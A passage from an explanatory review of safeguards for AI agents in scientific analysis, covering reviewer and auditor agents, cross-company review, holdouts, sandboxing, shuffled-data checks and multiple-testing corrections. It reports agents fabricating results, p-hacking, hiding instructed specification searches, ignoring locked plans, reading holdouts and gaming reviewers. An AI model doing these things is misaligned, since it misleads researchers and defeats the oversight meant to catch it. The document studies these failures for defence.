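The physics reviewer gets only the original request and the work under review. Moreno and colleagues withhold the system's rules, checklists and earlier comments so that it judges the work as an outside referee would. The critical reviewer gets the rules and goes through them row by row. It also looks for results that have changed since an earlier phase and asks what a competing group would have included. A constructive reviewer suggests improvements, such as another cross-check. The other three have narrower jobs. One runs coded checks on the plots, one checks that the cited papers exist, and one inspects the layout of the final PDF.

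The main reviewers grade each problem A (blocking), B (important) or C (minor). A seventh agent, the arbiter, reads all the comments and the work itself, settles disagreements and adds anything the others missed. It then passes the work, sends it back or refers it to a human. The arbiter may not downgrade a red flag from the coded plot checks, such as a negative number of events, so the analyst can't explain it away.

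A panel reviews the statistical analysis before the agents see any real data in the region where a signal would appear, and again after they have seen a random 10% of that data. A human must then approve using the rest. The critical reviewer and the plot checker give the result from the full data a lighter check before the whole panel reads the final report.

In one analysis, the first draft claimed that the data ruled out the standard simulation programs "at high significance". The reviewers traced this claim to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties, a mistake similar to treating pupils in one class as unrelated, and the agents withdrew the claim.

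Other errors remained, including a contaminated estimate of one background process. Moreno and colleagues say that standard review should catch such errors, and that the agents mentioned most of them in their own reports. Some fixes would have needed a second analysis about as large as the first, and the panel had no way to make the agents do one. Some figures were nonsensical even after the coded checks.

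The reviewers and the analyst all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each reviewer started without memory of earlier sessions, so it didn't inherit the analyst's reasoning, but because it was the same model, it could still miss the same errors. Moreno and colleagues chose the reviewers and the number of rounds by judgement. They did not measure how many errors each reviewer caught, so nobody knows whether six reviewers work better than two.

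### The value of the full record

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, measured how much a reviewer gains from seeing how the work was done. Their system, DiscoveryAgent, saves every query, result and version of the code in an organised record. They took 50 claims from its report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to pick out the altered claims. Its score was

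F1 = 2c / (f + 25),

where f is the number of claims it flagged and c is the number it flagged correctly. A perfect auditor scores 1.

The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record but only 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims when it had only the report. This is unsurprising, since an inflated accuracy figure usually looks as plausible as the true one.

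The record also has to be easy to search. Auditors did worse with the records of two other systems, even though the evidence was in them. Kosmos had data in one colour band for 44.3% of the stars, but the altered report said 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true figure was in a separate file that the dataset summary pointed to. In the record of a coding agent, all three auditors missed an alteration for which the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

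Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors that the team had inserted into a paper. The four who had the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The four who also had the audit agent and the full record found an average of 3.50. The difference is large, but the groups were tiny and the experiment can't separate the effect of the agent from that of the record.

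The inserted errors all contradicted the record, so a reviewer could catch them by carefully checking the report against it. A selectively reported result is harder to catch because every number in the report can match the record.

### Reviewers from the same company

CrossAudit requires the reviewer's model to come from a different company than the analyst's, on the theory that a model is too lenient towards work by models from its own company. Dong tested this on short programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each reviewer read every program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if the reviewer found a fault serious enough to block it in any of those readings.

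A GPT model flagged 30.0% of the 110 faulty programs and 16.0% of the 150 correct ones. A stronger model from the same company as Haiku flagged 3.6% of the faulty ones and 3.3% of the correct ones.

The test supports the rule less strongly than it appears to, because the second model reported many problems but graded most of them as advice. When Dong counted every comment, however minor, the second model had commented on 59.1% of the faulty programs, compared with 34.5% for the GPT model. It had also commented on more of the correct programs, and the two models ran with different sampling settings. The test therefore measures how readily each model blocks a program more than how well it finds faults.

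In a separate test on scientific code, Haiku reviewed its own programs. Over eight readings, it flagged about 26% of the faulty programs and 18% of the correct ones, only slightly better than flagging at random. The GPT reviewer flagged 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones. Haiku is a small model, so its poor result may reflect limited ability more than leniency.

Repeating a review produces more false alarms. A single reading by the GPT reviewer flagged 61.7% of the faulty scientific programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. The other seven readings raised the share of faulty programs flagged by 11 percentage points and the share of correct programs flagged by 16.

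The wording of the task mattered even more. When the description began with the whole research problem, the GPT reviewer flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because a program for one step did not solve the whole problem. Rewriting the description to focus on the step cut this to 36.0%, but the reviewer also caught fewer faulty programs.

Several models together can find more problems than any one of them. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models together identified 20 of 24 known problems in a set of benchmark tasks, while the best single model identified 13. But a combined list also includes every model's false alarms. When Dong pooled reviewers from three model families on the short programs, they flagged 48.2% of the faulty ones and 36.0% of the correct ones.

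### Coded checks and model reviewers

Ordinary code catches some faults better than a model reviewer does. Dong had a program check whether the numbers in a report matched their source files, and it caught all 49 reports with a mismatch. But it missed the error in all 25 reports where the same wrong number appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The model reviewer flagged 23 of those 25.

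Of 140 faulty datasets, a program based on the data's documentation flagged 92 and the model flagged 65. Each caught some that the other missed, so together they flagged 112. The model flagged only 2.9% of the clean datasets.

Some apparent false alarms are correct. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found that reviewers rejected 20.3% of the programs that a benchmark labelled correct. The benchmark's checking code had never run some of its own tests, so many of the labels were wrong. With corrected labels, the figure fell to 5.9%. In Dong's study, the model also flagged real defects in items that were supposed to be clean.

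Tools help a model reviewer when they supply something it lacks. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers and compared twelve reviewer systems. One system that had to retrieve the cited papers before judging a citation caught citation errors at by far the highest rate. On the astrophysics papers, Claude found more mathematical and numerical errors when it ran in Claude Code than when it answered in a single call.

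### Finding errors in real papers

Tests with planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. *scicode-lint* (2026) describes a checker for methodological mistakes in scientific code. It was 97.7% accurate on files written for the test but 62% on code from published papers.

Small errors are also easier to miss, and repeating the check may not help. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), an LLM audited 24 flawed models three times each and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, where the researchers had reversed the direction of a weak effect.

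*Can AI do replications?* tests AI tools on ten real, not planted, problems that the economist Wiebe had found in a 2021 paper on whether inventors produce more patents when they work near many other inventors. For each problem, Wiebe gave a model the paper and the relevant code, asked whether the method was sound and the code correct, and graded the answer out of 10. GPT-5.2 averaged 5.8 and GPT-5.4 averaged 5.9. Refine, a review tool not designed to evaluate code, averaged 2.3.

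All three reviewers caught a fatal coding error. The code was supposed to calculate changes over time within each city, but it had not sorted the data by city, so some of the "changes" were differences between cities. Otherwise, the two GPT models caught quite different problems. GPT-5.2 noticed that the code added 0.00001 to the number of citations before taking logarithms, which reversed the sign of the estimate, but GPT-5.4 missed this. GPT-5.4 noticed some missing variables that GPT-5.2 had caught before but missed this time. Taking the better of their grades for each problem would give an average of 7.2.

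Both models did badly on a conceptual mistake, each scoring 3 out of 10. The paper tried to account for years in which inventors had no patents by grouping the data into longer periods. This can't work, because the data never record an inventor with zero patents.

These grades are one person's judgement of one paper. Wiebe made the task easier than an ordinary review by directing the models to the code behind each problem, and did not test how often they would object to sound work.

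*PRISM* (2026) measured how often reviews of papers missed flaws and how often they invented them. The most thorough AI reviewer found 64% of a pooled list of critical flaws, while human reviews found 31%. At least 3.6% of the flaws that AI reviewer reported were invented, compared with at least 16.2% for another AI system.

In an earlier experiment, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*) assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams during 2024. The teams had seven hours to reproduce a published result, find coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to work entirely through ChatGPT, without reading the paper or code themselves.

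| Team | Reproduced the result | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the low scores of the AI-led teams are now a poor guide to what current models can do. The comparison between the AI-assisted teams and the teams without AI may be less outdated, because it also depends on how closely people read a paper when they have an assistant.

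### An auditor for 4,946 analyses

Bertran and colleagues tested whether an auditor can stop agents trying to reach a particular conclusion. They gave agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis and a fixed estimand. The hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programmers slower, and that people who watch more television news hold policy views more closely tied to their ideology.

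The analysts ran on four models and had five personas, including one that was neutral, one that suspected the hypothesis was false and one that was convinced it was true. Agents with the confirmation-seeking persona had instructions to search exhaustively for the most supportive defensible analysis and present it as the main result. In the strongest version, they also had instructions not to mention this in their reports.

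Bertran and colleagues added an auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because some agents in pilot runs had invented all their results and others had recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. The auditor received the report and full transcript of each analysis. It scored the analysis on criteria such as whether the estimate matched the estimand and whether the conclusion followed from the estimate, then gave an overall verdict.

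It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 analyses, or 67%. The table shows the percentage that it excluded.

| Analyst's model | Sceptical | Neutral | Favourable | Confirmation-seeking | Strongly confirmation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 29% | 21% | 39% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31% | 29% | 31% | 82% | 84% |
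| All | 21% | 23% | 22% | 53% | 57% |

The auditor mentioned specification search and exaggerated conclusions far more often in its comments on confirmation-seeking analyses than on others, but it still passed nearly half of the confirmation-seeking ones. If half of all submitted analyses came from confirmation-seeking agents, these would still make up about 37% of the analyses passed by an auditor with these rates.

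The share of analyses that declared support for the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and most confirmation-seeking personas by 34 percentage points on television news and 66 on programming. Excluding the failed analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it. The sceptical and favourable personas differed much less, so an instruction to seek confirmation had a larger effect than a stated belief.

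Even the auditor's partial success may overstate its ability to recognise when an analyst has searched through specifications. If the transcripts included the analysts' instructions, the auditor could have read the order to search. The confirmation-seeking instructions also specified one-sided tests, while the auditor's criteria specified two-sided p-values, so the auditor may have rejected some analyses for that reason alone. None of the published criteria concerns how many specifications the analyst tried.

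The auditor, which ran on Sonnet 4.5, excluded only 3–8% of the ordinary analyses by that model, compared with 13–31% of those by the other models. It may have favoured its own style of analysis, or Sonnet may have been the best analyst. It excluded a larger share of the analyses by Haiku, another Claude model, than of those by Qwen3 235B, so it did not simply favour Claude models.

The auditor also failed to consistently catch an elementary mistake. In just under 1% of the analyses, the agent confused the direction of the effect, for example by declaring the hypothesis supported when the estimate had the opposite sign. Bertran and colleagues corrected these errors with a simple rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis.

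### Why a sound report can hide a search

The persona experiment in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* gave its reviewer, GPT-5.4, much less information. It received the question, a description of the data and a structured summary of the reported analysis, roughly what a reader learns from a published paper. It had to decide whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy.

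The reviewer agent passed 137 of 160 analyses (86%). Another agent had already checked each analysis and repaired its statistical inference where necessary, so this is not the pass rate for the analysts' original work. Pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas on any of the four questions, so review did little to remove the effect of the personas.

People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged a random sample of 40 analyses, with three people for each. They didn't know that AI agents had done the work. At least two of the three judges passed 31 of the 40 analyses, or 78%.

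The experts often disagreed with one another, with an average Gwet's AC1 of only 0.30 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The AI reviewer agreed with the expert majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, for an AC1 of 0.52. These figures suggest that it passed about five of the nine analyses that most experts failed. It was therefore a weak substitute for the experts on the cases that mattered most, although nine cases are very few and the experts' own standard was inconsistent.

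A better reviewer would catch more errors, but it could not detect selection from a summary. Suppose two agents send the school identical reports on the reading app. Both compare the same test scores, use the right method and get a p-value of 0.029. One agent planned this analysis in advance and ran nothing else. The other tried 40 outcomes and reported the best, so its p-value overstates the evidence. A reviewer that sees only the reports cannot tell which agent did this.

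Comparing a published analysis with alternatives can raise suspicion of selective reporting. Gao and Xiao describe a paper in which, of several ways to construct the sample, only the published one gave a p-value below 0.05. In another case, the published paper left out a test that had appeared in an earlier public version, and the effect was not significant when they reproduced that test. They caution that neither pattern establishes selective reporting, since the papers' authors may have had good reasons that they did not write down.

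A full transcript is much better evidence, although it covers only one session and can't show what the agent would have done with different data. These checks are still needed even when an agent polices itself. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that leading agents refused to select results in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another.

### How much a reviewer improves the results

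Suppose agents test 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. The tests detect 80% of real effects (80% power), so the agents report eight true findings. Trying many specifications has raised the false-positive rate to 30%, so they also report 27 false findings from the 90 false hypotheses, and 77% of their findings are false.

Adding a reviewer that rejects 40% of the false findings and 10% of the true ones leaves, on average, 16.2 false findings and 7.2 true ones, so 69% of the remaining findings are still false. If the agents had kept the false-positive rate at 5%, they would have reported only 4.5 false findings on average alongside the eight true ones.

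| | True findings | False findings | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, no review | 8 | 27 | 77% |
| Search, then review | 7.2 | 16.2 | 69% |
| 5% false-positive rate, no review | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 5% false-positive rate, then review | 7.2 | 2.7 | 27% |

In general, a reviewer multiplies the ratio of false to true findings by

(1 − d) / (1 − a),

where d is the share of false findings that it rejects and a is the share of true ones. Here the factor is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. To do as well as keeping the false-positive rate at 5%, the reviewer would have to reject 85% of the false findings while still rejecting only 10% of the true ones.

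The rates in this example are invented and may overstate how well a reviewer would do. Dong's GPT reviewer had a better factor in a single reading, about 0.48, which would lower the false share to 62%, but it was looking for faulty code. A false finding that comes from a search can have flawless code and a suitable test. If the reviewer can't tell such findings from true ones, it will reject both at the same rate, and the false share will stay at 77%.

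### How review can select results

The example assumes that a rejected finding is discarded. If the reviewer sends it back, the analyst can revise and resubmit it. Suppose the reviewer has a 40% chance of rejecting each version of a false finding, independently of its earlier verdicts, and allows three revisions. To stop the finding, it must reject four versions in a row, which happens 2.6% of the time. Almost all true findings get through as well, so the false share returns to 77%.

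Real verdicts are not independent, and many revisions fix real faults, so this is close to the worst case. But the analyst can also learn from the comments how to satisfy the reviewer without improving the work. In one of Dong's tests, adding a sentence to the reviewer's rules raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. After one revision, the pass rate on hidden tests rose by 5.4 percentage points, an increase that chance could explain.

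Review does more harm if the reviewer prefers certain results. Suppose there is no effect, and the reviewer accepts any significant result but sends back the others as inconclusive. If each of three revisions is a new independent test, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 18.5%. The reviewer could do this without mentioning p-values, by asking for another outcome measure whenever the result looks weak.

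*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found a preference of this kind in two systems that automate machine learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both use a scoring step to choose among candidate experiments. The choice should depend only on each candidate's performance on the training and validation data, because the test data are meant to give a fair estimate of performance after the choice.

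The researchers gave each system sets of five candidates. Normally, the candidate that did best in training and validation also had the best test result, and The AI Scientist v2 chose it 82% of the time and never chose the worst. When the researchers reversed the test results, so that the candidate that did worst in training and validation had the best test result, the system chose that candidate 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory chose it 1% of the time with the original test results and 10% with the reversed ones.

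Hiding the results from the reviewer prevents this. In Moreno and colleagues' system, the panel first judges the method on simulated data, when neither the panel nor the analyst knows what the real signal looks like. At that stage the panel can demand any number of changes without favouring a result. The protection ends when the agents see the full data, and they changed the Higgs measurement from 0.34 to 1.20 after that point.

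If a reviewer has to see the results, the pipeline can at least restrict what a revision may change. CrossAudit blocks edits outside the part of the work under review and alerts the reviewer if the analyst deletes a check or skips a test. A data analysis pipeline could flag any revision that changes the outcome, the sample or the statistical test. It should also save each rejected version with its estimate and p-value, so readers can see whether the effect grew with each round of comments.

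## Fixing the analysis in advance and correcting for the search

A reviewer agent judges an analysis after the search is over. Other safeguards restrict what the agents can search or adjust the result to account for the search. Their advantage over a reviewer's opinion is that each comes with a mathematical guarantee or a measurable error rate. But the guarantees hold only under conditions that a pipeline can easily break.

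### Locking the plan before agents see outcomes

If the school fixes its outcome, sample and test before anyone sees the scores, the false-positive rate really is 5%. With agents, software can enforce the plan. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for brain imaging. An LLM turns the research question into a structured file that names the estimand, the expected direction, the datasets, the variables to adjust for, the number of tests and the criteria for success. Before reading any outcome data, the system locks the file and computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the plan. Fixed scripts then run the analysis, and the LLM only writes up the results.

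By default, a finding must pass five checks:

- It stays significant after a correction for every test.
- The groups don't differ in some unadjusted way, such as the scanner used.
- The design has at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect.
- At least 60% of the alternative analyses listed in the plan agree.
- The effect appears again in separate data.

For the first check, the number of tests is the largest of three counts: the number declared in the plan, the number recorded in the agent's log and the number fitted by the scripts. If an agent declares one test but runs 25, the correction is for 25 tests.

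Wei and colleagues tried CONFIRM on 150 claims with deliberate flaws. It supported at most 3% of them, compared with 23–38% for systems that relied on an LLM's judgement or a simple rule. The test favoured CONFIRM, because each flaw broke a rule it was built to check. CONFIRM also recovered at most 61% of the claims that the published literature supports. Some of the rest may be wrong, but others are probably real effects that the checks rejected.

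A locked plan only helps if the agent follows it. In the study of eye patients, the agent included a variable that the plan excluded, and in the immigration runs, Claude Code sometimes ignored its own decision rules. Using fixed scripts to carry out the plan prevents this. Vagueness is harder to fix, because a plan like "test whether the app improves reading" leaves every choice about the analysis open.

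An agent can also lock many plans and report only the one that worked. If the app does nothing and the agent locks 20 plans for 20 independent tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed, and that plan's hash will still be genuine. Readers need a list of all the plans. They also need evidence that the agent hadn't already seen the data, which is difficult to provide for a well-known public dataset whose published results the model may remember.

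The word "preregistered" can therefore mean different things. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes another brain imaging platform, distinguishes three tiers of preregistration strength. Only its public reference example had a sealed plan that the platform executed from start to finish. Two analyses by collaborators ran under decision rules fixed in advance, and the platform audited a third only after it was complete.

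### Testing on data the agents haven't seen

When nobody knows enough to write a good plan, the agents can explore part of the data and test what they find on the rest, known as the holdout. The school could give them the data for a random half of the pupils. They can make as many plots and run as many tests on that half as they like, but they must then choose one analysis and run it once on the other half. Chance patterns in the holdout scores can't have influenced that choice, because the agents hadn't seen them, so the false-positive rate is 5% again.

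Holding out data leaves a smaller sample for the test. If a test on all the data would detect a real effect 80% of the time, the same test on half the data would detect it only about 51% of the time. Simulations avoid this problem because S-Researcher can produce a new holdout by running the simulation again. The new holdout protects against chance patterns, but not against a fault in the simulator.

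The split also has to keep groups in the data together. If the school gave out the app by class, all pupils from the same class must go in the same half. Otherwise an unusually good teacher in one of the app classes would raise the scores in both halves, and the teacher's effect would be mistaken for the app's in the holdout too.

An agent can defeat a holdout simply by reading it, and Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, argues that telling the agent not to look is too fragile. Sargsyan's solution is to run the agent's code in a sandbox that doesn't contain the holdout file. In tests, code in the sandbox couldn't read the file even when given its exact path. A separate program that the agent can't change then runs the statistical test. However, the sandbox was still a standalone component, and the case studies relied on the weaker protection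 of passing the agent's code only the exploration data.

A sandbox cannot hide data that the agent can get elsewhere. Sargsyan gives the example of a wine dataset that comes with a popular Python library, so any program can load all of it without opening the hidden file.

Agents can also undermine a holdout by reusing it. If they revise the analysis after a failed test and try again on the same holdout, it becomes part of the exploration, and the false-positive rate rises with each attempt.

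### The reusable holdout

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed that reusing a holdout set can badly overstate accuracy. They simulated 10,000 variables and a coin-flip label, with 10,000 records for exploration and another 10,000 in the holdout. Their simulated analyst kept variables that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them to predict the label. On the same holdout, the predictions were over 63% accurate, although no method can be expected to predict a coin flip more than 50% of the time. Each variable would have a correlation of only about 0.015 with the label in the holdout, but combining 500 of these chance correlations is enough to produce the higher accuracy.

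Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout:

1. The analyst asks about an average between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct predictions.
2. The program computes it on both the exploration data and the holdout.
3. If the two values are close, the program returns the exploration value, so the analyst learns only that they agree.
4. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout value with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
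5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst learns very little about the holdout from each answer, so can't easily fit an analysis to its chance patterns. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result. When 20 of the variables really were related to the label, the analyst still found a good way to predict it.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer is close to the truth for the whole population until the budget runs out. The number of questions can be enormous if few of them reveal overfitting, a pattern that exists only in the exploration data. But for 100 questions, answers within 0.1 of the truth, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the proof's formula requires a holdout of about 1.4 million records. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiments and note that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use.

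Thresholdout therefore suits large prediction problems better than a school trial. Its proof also assumes that the records are independent, which pupils in the same class are not, and the method returns averages instead of p-values. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) covers a much wider range of hypotheses and has a simpler purpose. Scientists form hypotheses on separate exploration data, then use the holdout to confirm them before publication.

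### Running the whole pipeline on shuffled data

No formula gives the false-positive rate of a pipeline in which a planner picks the metrics, a reviewer asks for new figures and an agent chooses tests along the way, so the school can measure the rate by simulation. It repeatedly shuffles the record of which pupils got the app, which removes any real effect, and runs the entire pipeline on each shuffled dataset. If 30 of 100 shuffled datasets lead to a report that the app works, the false-positive rate is about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 40%.

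The same runs can correct the original finding. Suppose the pipeline's best p-value on the real data is 0.004. The corrected p-value is

(x + 1) / (M + 1),

where M is the number of shuffled runs and x is the number that produced a result at least as extreme. If 39 of 199 shuffled runs found a p-value of 0.004 or lower, the corrected value is 40/200, or 0.20. The shuffled runs searched just as hard as the real one, so nobody has to count the tests.

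*Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity* (2026) used this method to check a predictive model, shuffling the patients' outcomes 200 times and repeating all the tuning and testing each time. With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. At the persona experiment's prices, 199 shuffled runs would cost about $334, a small expense for an important study.

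Rewolinski and colleagues turned their shuffled-data experiment into two checks. For each of 11 datasets, they had GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no question on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). They ran it 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data, with changes that shouldn't matter, such as different column names or a leading statement in the question. A "yes" passed if the average answer on the real data was clearly above 50 and the two sets of answers overlapped little.

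Five datasets passed both checks. Another five failed both, because the average answer on the real data was below 50. For the remaining dataset, the average answer was 55.8, a weak yes, but the answers overlapped too much with those the agent gave about noise. A user who ran the agent once on this dataset could easily have got a confident yes. The agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

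Shuffled data can mislead too. If the school gave out the app by class, it must shuffle whole classes. Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled every column separately, which also breaks obvious relationships such as the one between height and weight. An agent might notice that the data look strange and become more careful than usual, which would make the pipeline seem safer than it is. Shuffling only the treatment avoids most of this problem.

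A shuffled run also misses the part of the search where a user objects to a disappointing result and asks for another look. And the check detects only findings that come from noise. If the pupils with the app also had better teachers, the difference in scores is real and will pass the check, even though the app didn't cause it.

### Correcting ten tests

If the school knows how many tests the agents ran, it can correct the p-values directly. Suppose the agents tested ten outcomes and got p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.014 and 0.03, with the other six above 0.05. Without a correction, the school would report four findings.

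The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here ten, so each p-value must be at or below 0.005 to pass. Only the first p-value does. The correction keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%, however the tests are related.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The second p-value, 0.009, is above 0.0056, so Holm's method also keeps one finding.

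The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k/10. It then keeps every finding up to the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Here that is rank 3, so the school keeps three findings. The standard guarantee requires tests that are independent or related in certain ways.

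| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit if only four tests are disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0125 |
| 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0375 |
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.05 |
| Findings kept | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The last column shows the results if the agent reports only its four significant tests. Benjamini–Hochberg and Holm then keep all four, and Bonferroni keeps two. The agent could truthfully state that it corrected for multiple testing, but the correction would have achieved almost nothing. If the agent had run 40 tests, with the other 36 above 0.05, none of the three methods would keep any finding when applied to all 40.

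A correction is therefore only as accurate as the log of tests. Agents can miscount their own tests, as Kucharski's may have done, so the software should count them. Even a perfect count of tests leaves out the patterns that an agent looked for in figures. A correction also cannot fix an invalid p-value, such as one from a test that ignores clustering in the data.

Another practical problem with Benjamini–Hochberg is that it can't be applied until all the p-values are available, but an agent usually chooses its next test based on the last result. Sargsyan's system instead uses LORD, which treats the permitted error rate as a limited supply. Every test uses some of it, and every discovery restores some. The software won't let an agent run a test without deducting from the supply. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, this kept the false discovery rate near 1%, compared with 41% when every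 test used the ordinary 0.05 threshold.

The target was 5%, so a rate of 1% suggests that the method is stricter than necessary. With Sargsyan's settings, the first p-value must be at or below 0.00027, and the limit keeps falling until a result passes. None of the school's ten results would pass, whatever order they were tested in.

### E-values and POPPER

P-values are awkward to combine when an agent decides after each test whether to run another. E-values are designed for this situation. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. A large value is evidence of an effect.

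The tests can be thought of as a series of bets. The school starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the app does nothing. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, so the school can't expect to make money. It stakes all its money on each new test, so the payoffs multiply. If it ever reaches £20, either the claim is false or the school has been very lucky.

The chance of reaching £20 by luck is at most 5%. If the school reached £20 more than one time in 20, those cases alone would bring its average above £1, which can't happen if the bets are fair. This holds even if the school checks its winnings after every test and stops as soon as it reaches £20. A product of 20 is therefore enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, and in general the product must reach 1 divided by the permitted error rate.

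Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this idea into a system called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper. It converts each p-value into an e-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. With κ = 0.5, this is 1 divided by twice the square root of p. Suppose the school runs trials with three separate groups of pupils and gets p-values of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.0025. The e-values are 2.5, 1 and 10, and their product is 25, which is enough. A completely uninformative p-value of 1 gives an e-value of 0.5, so a failed test halves the evidence. A single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20 by itself.

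In POPPER, a design agent proposes something that should be observable if the main hypothesis is true. A relevance checker, also an LLM, rejects proposals that don't bear on the hypothesis. An execution agent then writes the code and reports a p-value. One example tested the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune signalling protein. The first test gave a p-value of 1, and the second gave 0.0088, which brought the product to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth gave 0.00047. The final product was 30.78, which matches the formula if the system counted the third test as a p-value of 1.

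Huang and colleagues measured the error rate on data with shuffled columns, where every hypothesis was false. They allowed an error rate of 10%, so the product had to reach only 10.

| Method | Mixed hypotheses from six fields | First immune protein | Second immune protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

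POPPER detected about 58–64% of the real effects. These results are good, but they depend on the agents as well as the mathematics. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 3.5, and with the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 the error rate was 23% on the mixed hypotheses and 78% on the first immune protein. The relevance checker matters because the proof assumes that each test could succeed only by chance if the main hypothesis were false. For example, "Pupils with the app spend more time looking at screens" is probably true whether or not the app improves reading, so testing it would add false evidence that the app works.

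Multiplying e-values also requires fresh evidence for each one. Suppose an agent runs a test on the school's data and gets a p-value of 0.1, which gives an e-value of 1.58. If it repeats the same test ten times and multiplies the e-values, it gets about 98 without learning anything new. With ten copies of one test, any p-value below about 0.137 reaches 20, so the false-positive rate is 13.7% instead of at most 5%. Slightly different tests on the same pupils cause a milder version of this problem.

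To guard against this, POPPER gives its design agent only the names and descriptions of the columns, so the agent must choose each dataset without seeing the values. The execution agent does see the data, and it chooses between tests such as the t-test and Mann–Whitney partly by how the values are distributed. Part of the analysis is therefore still chosen after the data are visible, though the measured error rates suggest that this did little harm in these experiments.

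POPPER limits how often it accepts a false hypothesis, but if most of the hypotheses it tests are false, a large share of its findings can still be false. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. It controls the false discovery rate regardless of how the tests are related.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests e-BH on a related problem, in which LLMs search for patterns in how other AI models behave. Without a correction, 40–95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. Reserving half of the queries for testing and applying e-BH brought the rate down to about the 10% target, but also lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. The paper's own method, DISCO, recovers some of these because it doesn't need to fix the number of hypotheses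 in advance. In exchange, the part of the system that picks the next hypothesis receives only a coarse summary of the evidence so far.

The school's ten tests show how strict this protection can be. With κ = 0.5, the p-value of 0.004 becomes an e-value of 7.9. That test would need an e-value of at least 200 to be the only finding out of ten, and basic e-BH would keep none of the ten.

### When a model produces the data

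Locking the analysis isn't enough when a language model produces the data. If the school asks an LLM to rate pupils' essays, for example, the agents choose the model and word the prompt before they run any statistical test, and both choices can change the result. The shuffled-data check accounts for these choices only if the agents make them again for each shuffled dataset.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the problem in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 models redo 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science, such as judging a text's political ideology. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

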